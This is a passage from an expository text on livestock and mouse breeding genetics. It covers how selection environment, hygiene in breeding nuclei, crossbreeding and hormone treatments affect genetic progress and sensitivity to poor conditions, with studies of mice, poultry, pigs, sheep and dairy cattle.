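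Falconer extended the argument to breeders who use only one environment. Conditions vary within any barn, and some of the animals with the best records happened to get better conditions and had genes that helped them benefit. Selecting these animals should make their descendants more sensitive to small differences in care. In many selection experiments, heritability fell while the total variation stayed the same or grew, so variation due to the environment must have increased, as this argument predicts.

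### Mice on two diets

Nielsen and Andersen (1987) ran one of the clearest of these experiments, reported in *Selection for growth on normal and reduced protein diets in mice*. They used a normal diet with 19.3% protein and a poor one with 5.1%. On each diet they bred three lines for fast growth between three and nine weeks of age, three for slow growth over the same period, and three without selection. After six generations they split every line and raised half of the mice on each diet. The table gives the average growth in grams of the fast lines and their unselected controls on each diet, calculated from the published averages and differences.

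| Line | Normal diet | Low-protein diet | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, selected on normal diet | 17.0 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 12.7 |
| Controls on normal diet | 13.7 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 10.7 |
| Fast, selected on low-protein diet | 15.2 | 12.3 | 2.9 | 13.8 |
| Controls on low-protein diet | 12.6 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 10.3 |

Mice selected on the normal diet grew 3.3 g more than their controls on that diet, but only 0.6 g more on the poor one. They grew 8.7 g less on the poor diet than on the normal one, while their controls grew 6.0 g less. Selection on the poor diet made mice less sensitive, reducing this difference from 4.6 g to 2.9 g. The slow lines also fit the rule.

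The mice selected on the normal diet still grew slightly better than their controls on poor feed, and their average over both diets rose by 2.0 g. That rise accounts for about 60% of their gain on the normal diet, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest. In the experiments Falconer reviewed, the rise in the average accounted for between 49% and 99% of the gain from upward selection in the good environment. Selection in good conditions usually made animals better on average as well as more sensitive.

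Gains from selection on poor feed carried over to normal feed better than the reverse. Nielsen and Andersen estimated the genetic correlation between growth on the two diets at 0.16 from the lines selected on normal feed and 0.51 from the lines selected on poor feed, though in theory the two estimates should agree. Falconer's 1960 experiment had already shown a more extreme difference. He selected mice for 13 generations on either ordinary pellets or pellets diluted with ground oat husks. The mice selected on ordinary pellets grew no better than the original stock on diluted ones, but the mice selected on diluted pellets grew as well on ordinary pellets as the mice selected on ordinary pellets did. Falconer concluded that breeders should select in the worst conditions their animals would have to face.

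Falconer later withdrew the reasoning behind that advice. In *Nutritional influences on the outcome of selection* (1977), he thought the lopsided result was most likely due to random genetic drift, because each line had few parents. By 1990 he had shown that theory gives no general reason to expect selection in bad conditions to raise the average more. In the experiments he reviewed, selection against the direction of the environment changed the average more in 14 of 21 cases and less in 5, but he doubted that the advantage was real. Nielsen and Andersen also found no reliable effect of the selection diet on the average response.

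In the 1977 paper, the two lines of mice also differed in how they ate and how much fat they had. On diluted pellets, males from the line selected on ordinary feed threw away 65% of the food they took, including much that they could have eaten. Males from the line selected on diluted pellets threw away 46%, mostly husks. They ate 110 g in three weeks and gained 11.1 g, compared with 67 g and 1.7 g for males from the ordinary-feed line, though there were only four mice in each group. The line selected on diluted pellets had less fat when both lines ate ordinary feed.

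Groen Kennisnet's *Evidence for the resource allocation model* uses a mouse experiment with two protein levels to support resource allocation theory. The leaner bodies of Falconer's mice fit that theory, but their skill at sorting husks has little to do with it. That skill might be useless in a heatwave or a disease outbreak, so breeding animals to cope with one hardship may not prepare them for another.

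### Evidence from farm animals

Livestock can be selected for growth on poor feed. *Genetic differences in protein requirement of growing swine* describes pigs whose parents had gained weight fastest on a low-protein diet. Control pigs fed 16% protein did not grow significantly faster than these pigs did on 10%.

Breeders usually improve the animals and the farms together. Kolmodin and Bijma cite an earlier simulation by Kolmodin and colleagues in which this combination made the simulated population more sensitive. In their own equations, if level and slope are genetically uncorrelated, selection in average conditions leaves the slope unchanged, and selection in better conditions makes it steeper. If the correlation is 0.4, breeders must select in worse than average conditions to keep the slope constant. These conditions are about 1.2 standard deviations below the average environment when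 genotypes differ little in slope, and 0.3 below when they differ a lot. Kolmodin and Bijma acknowledge that such conditions may be ethically unacceptable, and they would restrict harsh tests to a small part of the population.

A steep slope is also an advantage on a farm that can guarantee good conditions. Rauw and Gomez-Raya note that each improvement in feeding or care brings a larger return there, and the risk of a sharp fall in output stays low.

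Sows seem to show the expected link between output and sensitivity. Rauw and Gomez-Raya summarise a study by Knap and Su (2008) of litter size in two lines from the pig-breeding company PIC and in their cross, on farms in the Americas, Europe, Asia and Australia. Sows with a high capacity for large litters nearly always also had steep slopes, and the same pattern held genetically. Knap and Su expected these sows' litters to shrink sharply in bad conditions. But the slopes had low heritability, so further selection for litter size would increase sensitivity only slowly. As Knap and Su added data, their estimate of the genetic part of sensitivity also shrank, and reranking became less frequent.

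Estimated slopes help breeders only if they predict how later offspring will perform. Waters, Clark and colleagues tested this for body weight after weaning in *Validation of reaction norm breeding values for robustness in Australian sheep* (2024). They scored each group's environment by how fast its lambs grew. They estimated the slopes of 337 sires from two thirds of their lambs and compared these with the slopes in the remaining third. The average correlation was 0.21, against 0.67 for the level. When they used lambs born up to 2010 to predict lambs born in 2011, the correlation for the slope was 0.28.

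These figures are low partly because the slopes in the test lambs are noisy. A simulation with the same genetic variation gave a correlation of only 0.12. In a second check, the researchers estimated slopes for the same sires separately in research flocks and in commercial stud flocks. For sires with many lambs in both, the two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.33, close to the 0.37 possible given the accuracy of the estimates. Sheep breeders could therefore select for flatter slopes, provided they use each sire in a wide range of conditions.

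The sheep data don't show clearly whether selecting for weight makes lambs more sensitive. In the first analysis, the genetic correlation between level and slope was 0.04, which implies that selection would have almost no effect on sensitivity. In the second, it was 0.64 in the research flocks and 0.60 in the stud flocks, which implies that selection would increase sensitivity. Waters and colleagues suspect that the way each model handled unexplained variation contributed to the difference, but the two analyses also used different animals.

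### Steep lines that seldom cross

Most of the evidence that the problem is not large in practice comes from dairy cattle. Rauw and Gomez-Raya review many studies that compared the daughters of the same bulls across herds within one country or region. In the Netherlands, 12 of 14 measures of the herd environment had a significant effect on the reaction norms, but bulls rarely changed rank. Danish and German studies found small interactions with little or no reranking. An Australian study that included fertility and survival as well as milk found no reranking large enough to matter economically. In the Nordic countries, one analysis found little reranking except between extreme environments, but another found that reaction norms crossed for both protein yield and fertility.

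A dairy farmer choosing semen within one of these countries can therefore mostly trust a single ranking. The studies cover conditions in ordinary recorded herds, so they are less informative about what happens when a farm loses its support. Reranking was more common among Brazilian beef cattle, and one study there found that imported North American Angus bulls were more sensitive than local ones. Dairy researchers also found clearer differences when they put North American Holsteins on New Zealand pasture.

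Rankings can also stay the same when losses are large. If the most productive bull's daughters lose the most milk on a poor farm but still give more than the others, the bulls keep their order and the gaps between them shrink.

A fan of this kind may be only an effect of scale. If poor feed cuts every animal's output by 20%, an animal that produces 50 units loses 10 and one that produces 100 loses 20. The second has the steeper slope, but both lose the same proportion of their output. Falconer gives a simple test for this. If the fan is only an effect of scale, sensitivity should rise by the same factor as average performance.

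Scale could explain some of the mouse results but not others. The mice selected on the normal diet grew 19% more on average than their controls, so scale alone would raise the gap between diets from 6.0 to 7.1 g. The actual gap was 8.7 g, but each measured gap had a standard error of about 0.6 g, so chance could account for the rest. In the mice selected on poor feed, scale should have widened the gap from 4.6 to about 6.1 g, but the gap shrank to 2.9 g. The broilers are a clearer case of increased sensitivity. The better diet made the 1957 strain 7% heavier. The same percentage would have added about 154 g to the 2001 strain, but the better diet added 546 g.

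## Selecting pigs and poultry in clean herds for dirtier farms

Merks (1988), in *Genotype x environment interactions in pig breeding programmes*, describes a pig breeding programme as a pyramid. At the top is the nucleus, a few closely guarded purebred herds from which the company selects parents. Multiplication herds in the middle breed more animals from this stock and often cross the lines, for example by mating Landrace boars to Large White sows. Commercial farms at the bottom raise the crossbred offspring for meat. Some selection takes place at every level, but progress in the nucleus eventually determines how fast the whole pyramid improves. Poultry companies work in much the same way. Calus, Bos and colleagues (2020), in *The purebred-crossbred correlation in broilers and layers*, note that commercial birds usually combine four pure lines.

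The nucleus is much cleaner than the farms it supplies. *Use of genomic information to exploit genotype-by-environment interactions for body weight* (Chu, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the purebred birds of large companies are typically free of salmonella, mycoplasma, avian influenza and Newcastle disease, which remain chronic problems in many commercial flocks. An infection in the nucleus could destroy a pure line or spread down the breeding pyramid to farms around the world, so a bird that has lived on a commercial farm can't return to the nucleus. The company therefore has to choose parents from animals that have never lived in the conditions their descendants will face.

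The hygiene is sensible, but it is also a form of husbandry compensation. Like planned caesareans in the Belgian Blue, it hides a weakness in the animals the breeder must choose between.

### Why resistance disappears from the records

A health record often says only whether an animal fell ill. Geneticists assume that behind this yes or no lies a continuous scale of liability, to which genes and circumstances both contribute, and that an animal falls ill when its liability passes a threshold. The heritability of the yes-or-no record is then

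$$h^2_{\text{observed}} = \frac{h^2 z^2}{p(1-p)}$$

where $h^2$ is the heritability of liability, $p$ is the share of animals that fall ill, and $z$ is the height of the standard normal curve at the threshold that cuts off that share.

Suppose liability has a heritability of 0.10. On a farm where 20% of animals fall ill, $z$ is 0.280 and the observed heritability is 0.10 × 0.0784 / 0.16, or about 0.049. In a cleaner herd where 2% fall ill, $z$ is 0.048 and the observed heritability is about 0.012, which is three quarters lower even though the genes are the same. If no animals fall ill, the observed heritability is zero.

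Selecting in a clean herd can reduce genetic progress by more than it reduces heritability. If the breeder keeps all the healthy animals as parents and none of the sick ones, the average liability of the next generation falls by $h^2 z/(1-p)$ standard deviations. That is 0.035 on the dirty farm and 0.005 in the clean herd, a seventh as much. Selection in the clean herd removes only 2% of the animals, so most of those that would have fallen ill on the dirty farm still become parents.

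This calculation assumes that the same genes protect animals in both places, which may not hold if the two farms have different germs. It also matters less for problems that hygiene doesn't prevent, such as pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the vagina or rectum slip out of the sow's body. *Genetic parameters for pelvic organ prolapse in purebred and crossbred sows* reports that the genetic variance of the record was nearly three times as large in crossbreds as in purebreds. But the heritabilities were similar, at 0.11 and 0.09, and the genetic correlation between purebreds and crossbreds was 0.83, so the purebred records were still a good guide to genetic risk in crossbreds.

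### The same families on two kinds of farm

Growth can be measured in any environment, so a company can check how well growth in the nucleus predicts growth in commercial conditions. Chu and colleagues used data from the American company Cobb-Vantress, which had split families of full siblings between its biosecure nucleus and commercial conditions. After cleaning, the data covered 54,757 birds in the nucleus and 15,412 outside it, from 319 sires and 1,528 dams. At five weeks, males weighed an average of 2,183 g in the nucleus and 1,735 g in commercial conditions.

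The genetic correlation between body weight in the two places was between 0.48 and 0.54. All the birds were purebred, so crossbreeding can't explain the low correlation. Earlier studies had found correlations between 0.46 and 0.76, with the highest in slow-growing broilers and indigenous chickens. Chu and colleagues suspect that these highest estimates were slightly too high, because the studies were small and did not account for lasting effects of the mother.

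With a correlation of 0.5, the better of two birds in the nucleus is also the better one on the farm about two times in three, compared with one time in two by chance. With a correlation of 0.8, this rises to about four times in five.

For males at five weeks, one standard deviation of breeding value was about 102 g in the nucleus and 158 g in commercial conditions. The correlation between the two was 0.535, so if selection raises nucleus weight by 102 g, we should expect farm weight to rise by 0.535 × 158, or about 85 g. Farmers would get most of the gain that the company measured. But if the company could raise farm weight by one standard deviation instead, they would get 158 g. Because of the low correlation, farmers miss nearly half of the possible gain. Neither they nor the company would see this loss in their records, since both would see birds getting heavier.

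The same figures give little support to the idea that selection in the nucleus makes broilers more sensitive to bad conditions. The weight gap between nucleus and farm would widen by 17 g, but the gains are 4.7% of average weight in the nucleus and 4.9% on the farm, so the gap could widen simply because birds are heavier in the nucleus.

These results also count against Hammond's argument for selecting in good conditions, where he expected genetic differences to show more clearly. Heritability was lower in the nucleus (0.27 to 0.30) than in commercial conditions (0.31 to 0.37). By the formula for indirect responses in the previous section, selection in the nucleus could then give faster progress on farms only if the company also selected harder there. This pattern may not be general, because an earlier study of four broiler lines found higher heritability in the nucleus for three of them.

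### Crossbreeding or dirt

In pigs, most of the evidence compares purebreds in the nucleus with crossbreds on farms, so the animals differ in both breeding and environment. Wientjes and Calus (2017), in *The purebred-crossbred correlation in pigs*, reviewed 201 estimates of the genetic correlation between purebred and crossbred performance, from 27 studies. Wageningen University's *The purebred-crossbred correlation shows that crossbred information is important* gives the average as 0.63. Half of the estimates lay between 0.45 and 0.87, and the average was around 0.6 in every group of traits, including growth and fertility.

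Crossbreeding lowers the correlation even without a difference in environment, because a gene's effect can depend on the other genes an animal carries. Suppose a line carries a harmful recessive variant, which does damage only in animals with two copies. If the other parent line lacks the variant, no crossbred offspring has two copies, so removing it would make the purebreds healthier but not the crossbreds.

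Records from nucleus and commercial herds may also measure different things. *Genetic relationship between purebred and crossbred sow longevity* (Abell, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) compared 11,506 purebred sows in nucleus herds with 12,897 crossbred sows in commercial herds of the same company. Nucleus sows left after 2.5 litters on average and commercial sows after 3.8. A nucleus sow often leaves because the company has a younger one with better breeding values, so her time in the herd is a poor guide to how long her daughters will last on a farm. The genetic correlations between purebred and crossbred sows for staying in the herd were about 0.4, but the estimates were too uncertain to differ significantly from zero. No sire had daughters in both kinds of herd, which made a real correlation hard to detect.

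Calus and colleagues treat the overall correlation as a product:

$$r_{pc} = r_{GG} \times r_{GE} \times r_{TD}$$

The three factors are the correlations due to genetic background, environment and trait definition. An average of 0.63 could be 0.7 × 0.9 × 1, in which case crossbreeding lowers it most and a company could learn most of what it needs from crossbreds in clean barns. It could also be 0.9 × 0.7 × 1, in which case the environment lowers it most and the company would need records from dirty barns.

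For pigs, Wientjes and Calus concluded that the environment appeared to contribute less than genetic background. If so, a correlation of 0.63 is weak evidence that frailty goes unnoticed in clean herds. But few farms in such studies are as dirty as farms can get. *Daily feed intake patterns of purebred nucleus boars as genetic indicators* reports that when crossbred pigs faced a severe mix of natural infections, their growth had a genetic correlation of only 0.37 with the growth of purebreds in the nucleus.

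The evidence for hens suggests the opposite. Calus and colleagues found very high correlations between purebred and crossbred laying rates when the birds shared an environment, and relatively low ones when they did not. The environment did not seem to affect egg weight. Only 5 of their 14 studies included both sources of difference, so the comparison is mostly between studies rather than within them.

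Some traits carry over well. *Genomic selection for crossbred performance accounting for breed-specific effects* reports correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 for litter size and length of pregnancy in pigs. *Genic and non-genic SNP contributions to additive and dominance genetic effects* reports correlations of 0.83 to 0.92 for growth, backfat and meat acidity in Piétrain pigs and their crosses, though with wide margins of error.

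The genetic correlation between purebred and crossbred performance is lower for traits closer to robustness. Calus, Wientjes and colleagues (2023), in *The purebred-crossbred genetic correlation in poultry*, reviewed 150 estimates from 19 studies. The averages were 0.74 to 0.82 for the weight, quality and colour of eggs, 0.58 for the number of eggs, and 0.40 for resilience, meaning how little a disturbance affects the bird or how quickly it recovers. *Using egg production longitudinal recording to study the genetic background of resilience* reports correlations from 0.16 to 0.63 for egg production and indicators of resilience, in hens whose farms differed in climate, feed, barns and disease pressure. A breeder who relies on nucleus records can therefore predict the weight, quality and colour of crossbred hens' eggs more accurately than the hens' resilience.

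### Sending the siblings

Breeders can send some of a candidate's brothers and sisters to a farm, since they can't reproduce farm conditions in the nucleus. If the siblings do well on the farm, the candidate probably has useful genes for those conditions, even though it never leaves the nucleus.

With only a pedigree, this method can't separate full siblings, because they all get the same credit for their relatives' results. Genomic prediction helps to tell them apart. The company reads tens of thousands of DNA markers in each bird and uses a statistical model to find which stretches of DNA go with good performance on the farm. It can then favour the candidates that inherited those stretches. In the Cobb data, adding markers made predictions of farm weight more stable. Chu and colleagues predicted the breeding values of young genotyped birds with and without the latest records. For weight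 at five weeks, the correlation between the two sets of predictions was 0.62 using pedigree alone and 0.81 with markers added.

Each sibling sent to a commercial farm leaves one fewer candidate for selection in the nucleus. Chu, Alemu and colleagues (2018), in *Benefits of testing in both bio-secure and production environments in genomic selection*, simulated this trade-off for a programme that hatched 1,280 chicks in each round of selection and sent 0, 15, 30 or 45% of them to commercial farms. Gains in farm performance are given in genetic standard deviations per round, averaged over the schemes that tested siblings.

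| Genetic correlation, nucleus to farm | No siblings on farms | Siblings on farms | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.116 | 0.199 | 72% |
| 0.7 | 0.164 | 0.200 | 22% |

Sending 30% was about the best choice. With a correlation of 0.5 and a farm heritability of 0.25, it raised prediction accuracy from 0.37 to 0.78, while selection intensity among males fell only from 2.82 to 2.70. At a correlation of 0.9, sending siblings brought no significant gain, and sending 45% slowed progress.

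The simulation covered a single trait, left out crossbreeding, and ran the model with the true genetic parameters, which no real company knows. A company can test crossbred relatives instead of purebred siblings, so that the records reflect both the farm and the cross. But crossbreds are less closely related to the candidates, as Wientjes, Bijma and Calus (2020) point out in *Optimizing genomic reference populations to improve crossbred performance*.

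As a rule of thumb, breeders commonly regard reranking as serious enough to justify records from commercial farms when the genetic correlation is below 0.8. The Poultry Site's *How can genomic selection be optimized for crossbreeding in pig and poultry* (2021), reporting on a Wageningen review, gives about the same figure as the point below which crossbred data may be better than purebred data. The simulated results fit, since the benefit was clear at 0.7 and gone at 0.9, but the exact point will vary with the number of animals and the cost of testing them.

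The rule works poorly for diseases that never enter the nucleus. If none of a company's candidates has been exposed to mycoplasma, the company cannot judge their resistance to it from a correlation of 0.9 for growth. Chu and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that farm records could still be useful in selecting for disease resistance when the correlation for growth is high.

Cobb-Vantress, whose staff helped write the simulation study, has put its advice into practice. de Hollander, Breen and colleagues (2023), in *Selective genotyping strategies for a sib test scheme*, describe 24 selection flocks from which the company placed about 30% of the chicks in a commercial environment. The genetic correlation for body weight between the two environments was 0.59. Because genotyping is expensive, they also tested genotyping only some of the siblings. Genotyping the heaviest eighth and the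 lightest eighth gave predictions that correlated 0.94 with those from genotyping all of them, compared with 0.91 for a random quarter. Selecting the extremes also exaggerated the differences between candidates.

These flocks show that a company can run such a scheme, but the 72% still comes only from simulation. To check it, someone would have to select one line with sibling records and one without, then compare them on the same farms.

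Pig breeders still rely heavily on purebred records. *Opportunities to improve environmental sustainability of pork production through genetics* (Dekkers, 2025) describes modern programmes as recording traits and estimating breeding values on purebred candidates. It also reviews a projection in which ten generations of selection cut the cost of producing crossbred pigs by 20.5%. The projection assumes a correlation of 1 between purebred and crossbred performance. At the average correlation of 0.63, the saving would probably be much smaller.

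### When disease gets in

A disease outbreak gives breeders records they can't get from a clean herd. In *Genetics of reproductive performance across Porcine Reproductive and Respiratory Syndrome (PRRS)*, de Oliveira, Dunkelberger and colleagues (2025) studied four multiplication farms of the breeding company Topigs Norsvin, three in the United States and one in Spain. PRRS is a viral disease that kills piglets before and after birth. Each farm had one outbreak, which lasted between 99 and 162 days among the purebreds. The table gives genetic correlations between purebred sows' performance before the outbreak and in the later periods. The last column shows how many of the top 10% of animals before the outbreak were also in the top 10% during it.

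| Trait | Before and during | Before and after | Still in top 10% during |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piglets born, alive or dead | 0.99 | 0.94 | 42% |
| Piglets born alive | 0.72 | 0.95 | 20% |
| Piglets weaned | 0.51 | 0.69 | 16% |
| Share of live-born piglets weaned | 0.09 | 0.48 | 6% |

The virus hardly affected the total number of piglets born, but it did affect their survival. Selection for piglets born alive in healthy times should still help during an outbreak, because 0.72 is well above zero. Records from healthy times were almost useless for selecting on the share of piglets weaned during an outbreak. The farms also moved piglets between sows without fully recording it, so the weaning figures are less reliable than the birth figures.

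The last column overstates the reranking. Even for piglets born alive, where the correlation between the periods before and after the outbreak was 0.95, only 35% of the top animals were the same in both periods. Much of that reranking must come from imprecise breeding values, which also affect the comparison with the outbreak.

On these farms, crossbreeding mattered less than the virus for most traits at birth. The correlation between purebred and crossbred sows was 0.92 for piglets born alive, and at least 0.90 for six of the ten traits. This differs from the usual pattern in pig studies, perhaps because the purebreds and crossbreds lived on the same kind of farm.

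de Oliveira and colleagues recommend adding outbreak records to the genetic evaluation. Such records are scarce, since each sow had on average only one litter during an outbreak, and a company can't plan when the next one will come.

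## North American Holsteins on pasture

Breeders sell bull semen around the world, so dairy cows can also end up in conditions very different from those their ancestors were selected in. From the 1960s, New Zealand farmers bought semen from North American Holstein bulls, hoping for very high yields. Burke and Verkerk report in *The development of reproductive management practices in New Zealand* that the average share of North American genes in the farmers' replacement cows rose from 1.7% in 1970 to 40.6% in 2000. North American breeders had selected for milk yield, size and an angular frame, with little emphasis on fertility, in herds that calved all year and ate large amounts of concentrate (energy-rich feed such as grain). In New Zealand, the daughters of these bulls had to live mostly on grass.

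### Feed and time

In a confinement herd, the farmer brings the cows a total mixed ration, a blend of forage, grain and supplements with more energy in each mouthful than grass. This feed is available all year, so the cows can calve in any month. If a cow fails to conceive, the farmer can inseminate her again three weeks later, and again after that, for as long as her milk covers the cost of keeping her.

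Grass grows fastest in spring, so farmers with seasonal grazing herds want all their cows to calve within a few weeks of each other, at about the same date every year. Pregnancy lasts about 282 days, which leaves a cow 83 days to recover from one calving and conceive again. Burke and Verkerk explain that New Zealand farmers start mating 12 weeks after the planned start of calving and stop 10 to 14 weeks later. They generally cull cows that can't keep to the yearly cycle. A common measure of a herd's fertility is therefore its six-week in-calf rate, the share of cows pregnant six weeks after mating starts.

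Suppose one type of cow has a 34% chance of conceiving in each 21-day cycle and another has a 45% chance.

| Hypothetical chance per cycle | Pregnant after 6 weeks | After 12 weeks | After 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 56% | 81% | 98% |
| 45% | 70% | 91% | 99.7% |

These numbers are close to real ones. Teagasc's *Research Trials-Moorepark and DEXCEL* (2013), a set of slides from the Irish farm research agency, reports results from one season of a New Zealand trial. After six weeks, 56% of the North American cows and 70% of modern New Zealand cows were in calf. After twelve weeks, the figures were 83% and 90%.

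With a 12-week breeding season, the farmer in the example would have to cull about twice as many of the less fertile cows as of the more fertile ones. In a confinement herd that kept trying for 30 weeks, nearly all the cows of both types would be in calf, and the difference would appear only as later calvings and a larger semen bill. In practice some cows would still be empty, because those left at the end are the least fertile. Extra time is therefore one way husbandry compensates for poor fertility, and it relaxes natural selection against it.

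### The New Zealand trials

Kolver, Napper and colleagues (2000) compared 48 New Zealand and overseas Holstein-Friesian heifers, half fed only grass and half fed a total mixed ration. The overseas heifers gave more milk but no more milk solids (fat and protein). Heifers on the mixed ration produced more and ended lactation heavier than those on grass. On grass, the overseas heifers could not maintain an acceptable weight or body condition, a score of how much fat a cow carries. Only nine overseas heifers were on grass, too few to tell much about fertility.

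*A Comparison of Three Strains of Holstein-Friesian Grazed on Pasture* (Macdonald, Verkerk and colleagues, 2008) describes a later, larger trial of 45 cows with New Zealand genes typical of the 1970s, 60 with New Zealand genes of the 1990s and 60 with North American genes of the 1990s. The cows grazed for three years on allowances of 4.5 to 7.0 tonnes of feed a year. The researchers had chosen the two 1990s strains to have similar breeding values for milk traits.

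| | New Zealand, 1970s | New Zealand, 1990s | North American, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body condition (1 to 10) | 5.06 | 4.51 | 4.13 |
| Days in milk per year | 286 | 286 | 252 |
| In calf after six weeks | 69% | 69% | 54% |

Despite similar breeding values, the modern New Zealand cows gave 52 kg more milk solids a year than the North American ones, and the gap was the same at every feeding level. More feed improved body condition in both New Zealand strains but not in the North American one. Rossi, MacDonald and colleagues (2004) observed the cows at pasture and suggested that the North American strain could not eat enough grass and so used more body fat to produce a similar amount of milk solids.

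After about twenty more years of selection, the later of the two New Zealand strains was more productive and somewhat thinner than the earlier one, but its cows got in calf just as quickly. One plausible reason is that farmers had been culling cows that failed to conceive in time, so the grazing system selected for fertility while breeders selected for milk.

It is less clear why the North American cows conceived more slowly. Thin cows often start cycling late after calving, but these cows started 4 to 10 days earlier than the New Zealand strains. In the trial's first two years, McNaughton, Verkerk and colleagues (2003) found a gap of 20 days between two-year-olds of the North American strain and the modern New Zealand one. The problem must therefore arise after cycling resumes. A doctoral thesis on the same trial, *A comparison of reproductive performance and physiology of three genotypes*,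 found that after a failed insemination some of the North American cows ended their cycle unusually early, before a cow's body normally recognises a pregnancy. Even a healthy embryo might be lost in such a cow.

The thesis covered 272 animals up to the end of their second lactation and found no difference in final pregnancy rates. It found no reason to advise against overseas bulls, provided breeders had first proved them in New Zealand, but Macdonald and colleagues judged the strain unsuitable for traditional grazing. The two findings on pregnancy are compatible, because a gap at six weeks shrinks by the end of the season and is then harder to detect. Testing bulls locally is good advice in any case. *Genotype X environment interactions in dairy cattle* (2018) reports on daughters of New Zealand and Canadian bulls in both countries. Neither strain did relatively better at home, but the ratings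 of individual bulls in the two countries were only about half as strongly correlated as expected. A bull's rating in Canada was therefore a poor guide to his daughters' yields in New Zealand.

### More concentrate, more milk

If poor feeding caused the low fertility, better feeding should have corrected it. Researchers at Moorepark in Ireland tested three strains (high-production North American, high-durability North American and New Zealand) on three pasture systems. One system offered plenty of grass, one added extra concentrate, and one kept more cows on the land, which left less grass for each. The table combines Teagasc's figures with the milk responses reported in *The Interaction of Strain of Holstein-Friesian Cows and Pasture-Based Feed Systems* (Horan, Dillon and colleagues, 2005).

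| | High production | High durability | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk solids with plenty of grass | 491 kg | 460 kg | 486 kg |
| Milk solids with extra concentrate | 576 kg | 564 kg | 548 kg |
| Extra milk per kg of concentrate | 1.10 kg | 1.00 kg | 0.55 kg |
| In calf after six weeks | 60% | 66% | 73% |
| In calf at the end of the season | 80% | 85% | 93% |

Unlike in the New Zealand trial, the North American strains were more sensitive to feed than the New Zealand strain. The New Zealand cows gave 26 kg more milk solids than the high-durability cows on grass, but 16 kg less with extra concentrate.

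Concentrate did not do the same for fertility. *The effect of strain of Holstein-Friesian cow and feeding system* (Horan, Mee and colleagues, 2004) found that the feeding system had no significant effect on reproduction, but the New Zealand strain had higher pregnancy rates than the high-production strain, both at six weeks and overall. If a farmer culled every cow that was not pregnant and no others, 51% of the high-production cows would remain after three seasons, compared with 80% of the New Zealand cows. Breeding values for survival were -0.60 for the high-production strain, 0.10 for the high-durability strain and 0.89 for the New Zealand strain.

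The trial was too small to show that concentrate has no effect on fertility. It used 99 cows in the first year and 117 in each of the next two, divided equally among the nine combinations of strain and system. If the fertility results cover the same animals, each feeding system had 111 yearly records. With about two thirds of cows in calf after six weeks, the difference between two systems then has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The true difference would have to be about 18 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial could have missed an 8-point rise in the six-week rate from extra concentrate.

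The high-production strain most needed help, but its margin of error is about 22 points because only 37 of its records came from each system. All three systems were based on grass, so the trial did not test a full confinement ration. The comparison between strains is also weakened because the high-production and New Zealand strains each descended from only five bulls.

Other evidence suggests that extra feed has little effect, at least once a cow is milking. In *A comparison of energy balance and metabolic profiles*, Patton, Murphy and colleagues (2008) fed ten high-production North American cows and ten New Zealand cows from the Irish trial indoors for the first months of lactation, at first with unlimited silage and 8 kg of concentrate a day. Both strains had equally large energy deficits in early lactation and lost similar amounts of body condition. From about week 20, the New Zealand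 cows began to regain fat, while the North American cows kept using their feed to produce milk. Both strains started with condition scores of about 3.2, but by the end of lactation the New Zealand cows scored 2.85 and the North American cows 2.43.

Selection had changed how the cows divided their feed, as resource allocation theory would predict, so giving them more feed mostly produced more milk. Burke and Verkerk reach a similar conclusion from the wider literature. Extra feed in early lactation does little for the fertility of high-merit cows, but extra feed before calving, when a cow is not producing milk, improves her condition and helps her ovulate again sooner.

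### Drugs that keep cows in the herd

Husbandry also kept late-conceiving cows in grazing herds. New Zealand vets could induce these cows to calve early, which kept them on the herd's calving schedule and let farmers extend the mating season. Cows that would otherwise have been culled could stay and breed again. In the 1990s, vets induced 7 to 12% of the national herd each year. Induced cows gave 8% less milk than cows that calved naturally, and farmers found it distressing to kill the premature calves. Concern about welfare and export markets led the industry to cut the practice back, with a limit of 4% of any herd from mid-2012.

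New Zealand farmers also gave hormones to cows that had not started cycling. In field trials, 93% of treated cows were inseminated within 28 days, compared with 70% of untreated ones, but the treatment did not improve the six-week in-calf rate or reduce the number left empty. Burke and Verkerk warn that a treated herd may have the same problem every year because the cause remains.

Confinement herds rely more on hormones because heat is harder to spot there. Burke and Verkerk cite a detection rate of under 50% in intensively managed, high-yielding cows. Staff in the New Zealand strain trial detected 84% of heats. In a common programme, a first hormone injection prompts ovulation, a second a week later ends the cycle, and a third triggers another ovulation at a predictable time, when a technician inseminates the cow.

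Borchardt, Pohl and Heuwieser (2020), in *Luteal Presence and Ovarian Response*, write that these programmes mainly raise the chance that a cow is inseminated at all, rather than the chance that she conceives. Newer versions seem to raise both. Strickland, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *When Implementing the Presynch-11/Ovsynch Reproductive Management Program*, found that cows in their second or later lactation were over 60% more likely to become pregnant from an insemination after such a programme than from one after observed heat. The treatment can therefore compensate for low conception as well as weak heats.

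### What treatment does to the records

Treatment shrinks the differences that breeders need to see. Suppose that, without treatment, one bull's daughters have their first insemination 12 days earlier than another's. If farms treat half of each bull's daughters and inseminate the treated cows on the same day after calving, the recorded difference falls to 6 days. If farms treat only the cows that nobody has seen in heat, the difference may fall further, because more of the less fertile bull's daughters will be treated.

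This bias is difficult to measure in real herds. *Effect of synchronized breeding on genetic evaluations of fertility traits*, a Canadian study, compared bulls' rankings based on treated and untreated daughters for days to first insemination, days from first insemination to conception, and the two combined. Even the 100 bulls that ranked highest on all the records changed order considerably when the rankings used only treated or only untreated daughters. Splitting the data also makes the rankings noisier, so these changes give only an upper limit on the bias.

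Synchronisation does not hide every genetic difference in fertility. Moore, Crowe and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of delayed timing of artificial insemination with sex-sorted semen*, synchronised heifers in a seasonal grazing system, and those with better genetic merit for cow fertility were still more likely to become pregnant. Breeders can therefore still learn something about a treated animal's genes from whether she conceives, even when the date of her insemination reveals nothing about them.

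The US evaluation may change soon. *Modern Herds, Modern Hurdles* (McWhorter, 2025) presents nine updates proposed by the CDCB. The current formula for daughter pregnancy rate, the main US fertility trait, assumes that every farm waits 50 days after calving before inseminating a cow. The new formula would use each herd's actual waiting period, separately for first and later lactations. That should remove some of the effect of farm schedules, but none of the nine updates distinguishes cows treated with hormones from cows seen in heat. A proposed new trait, the number of days from first insemination to conception, would also favour treated cows if the hormone programme made them more likely to conceive.

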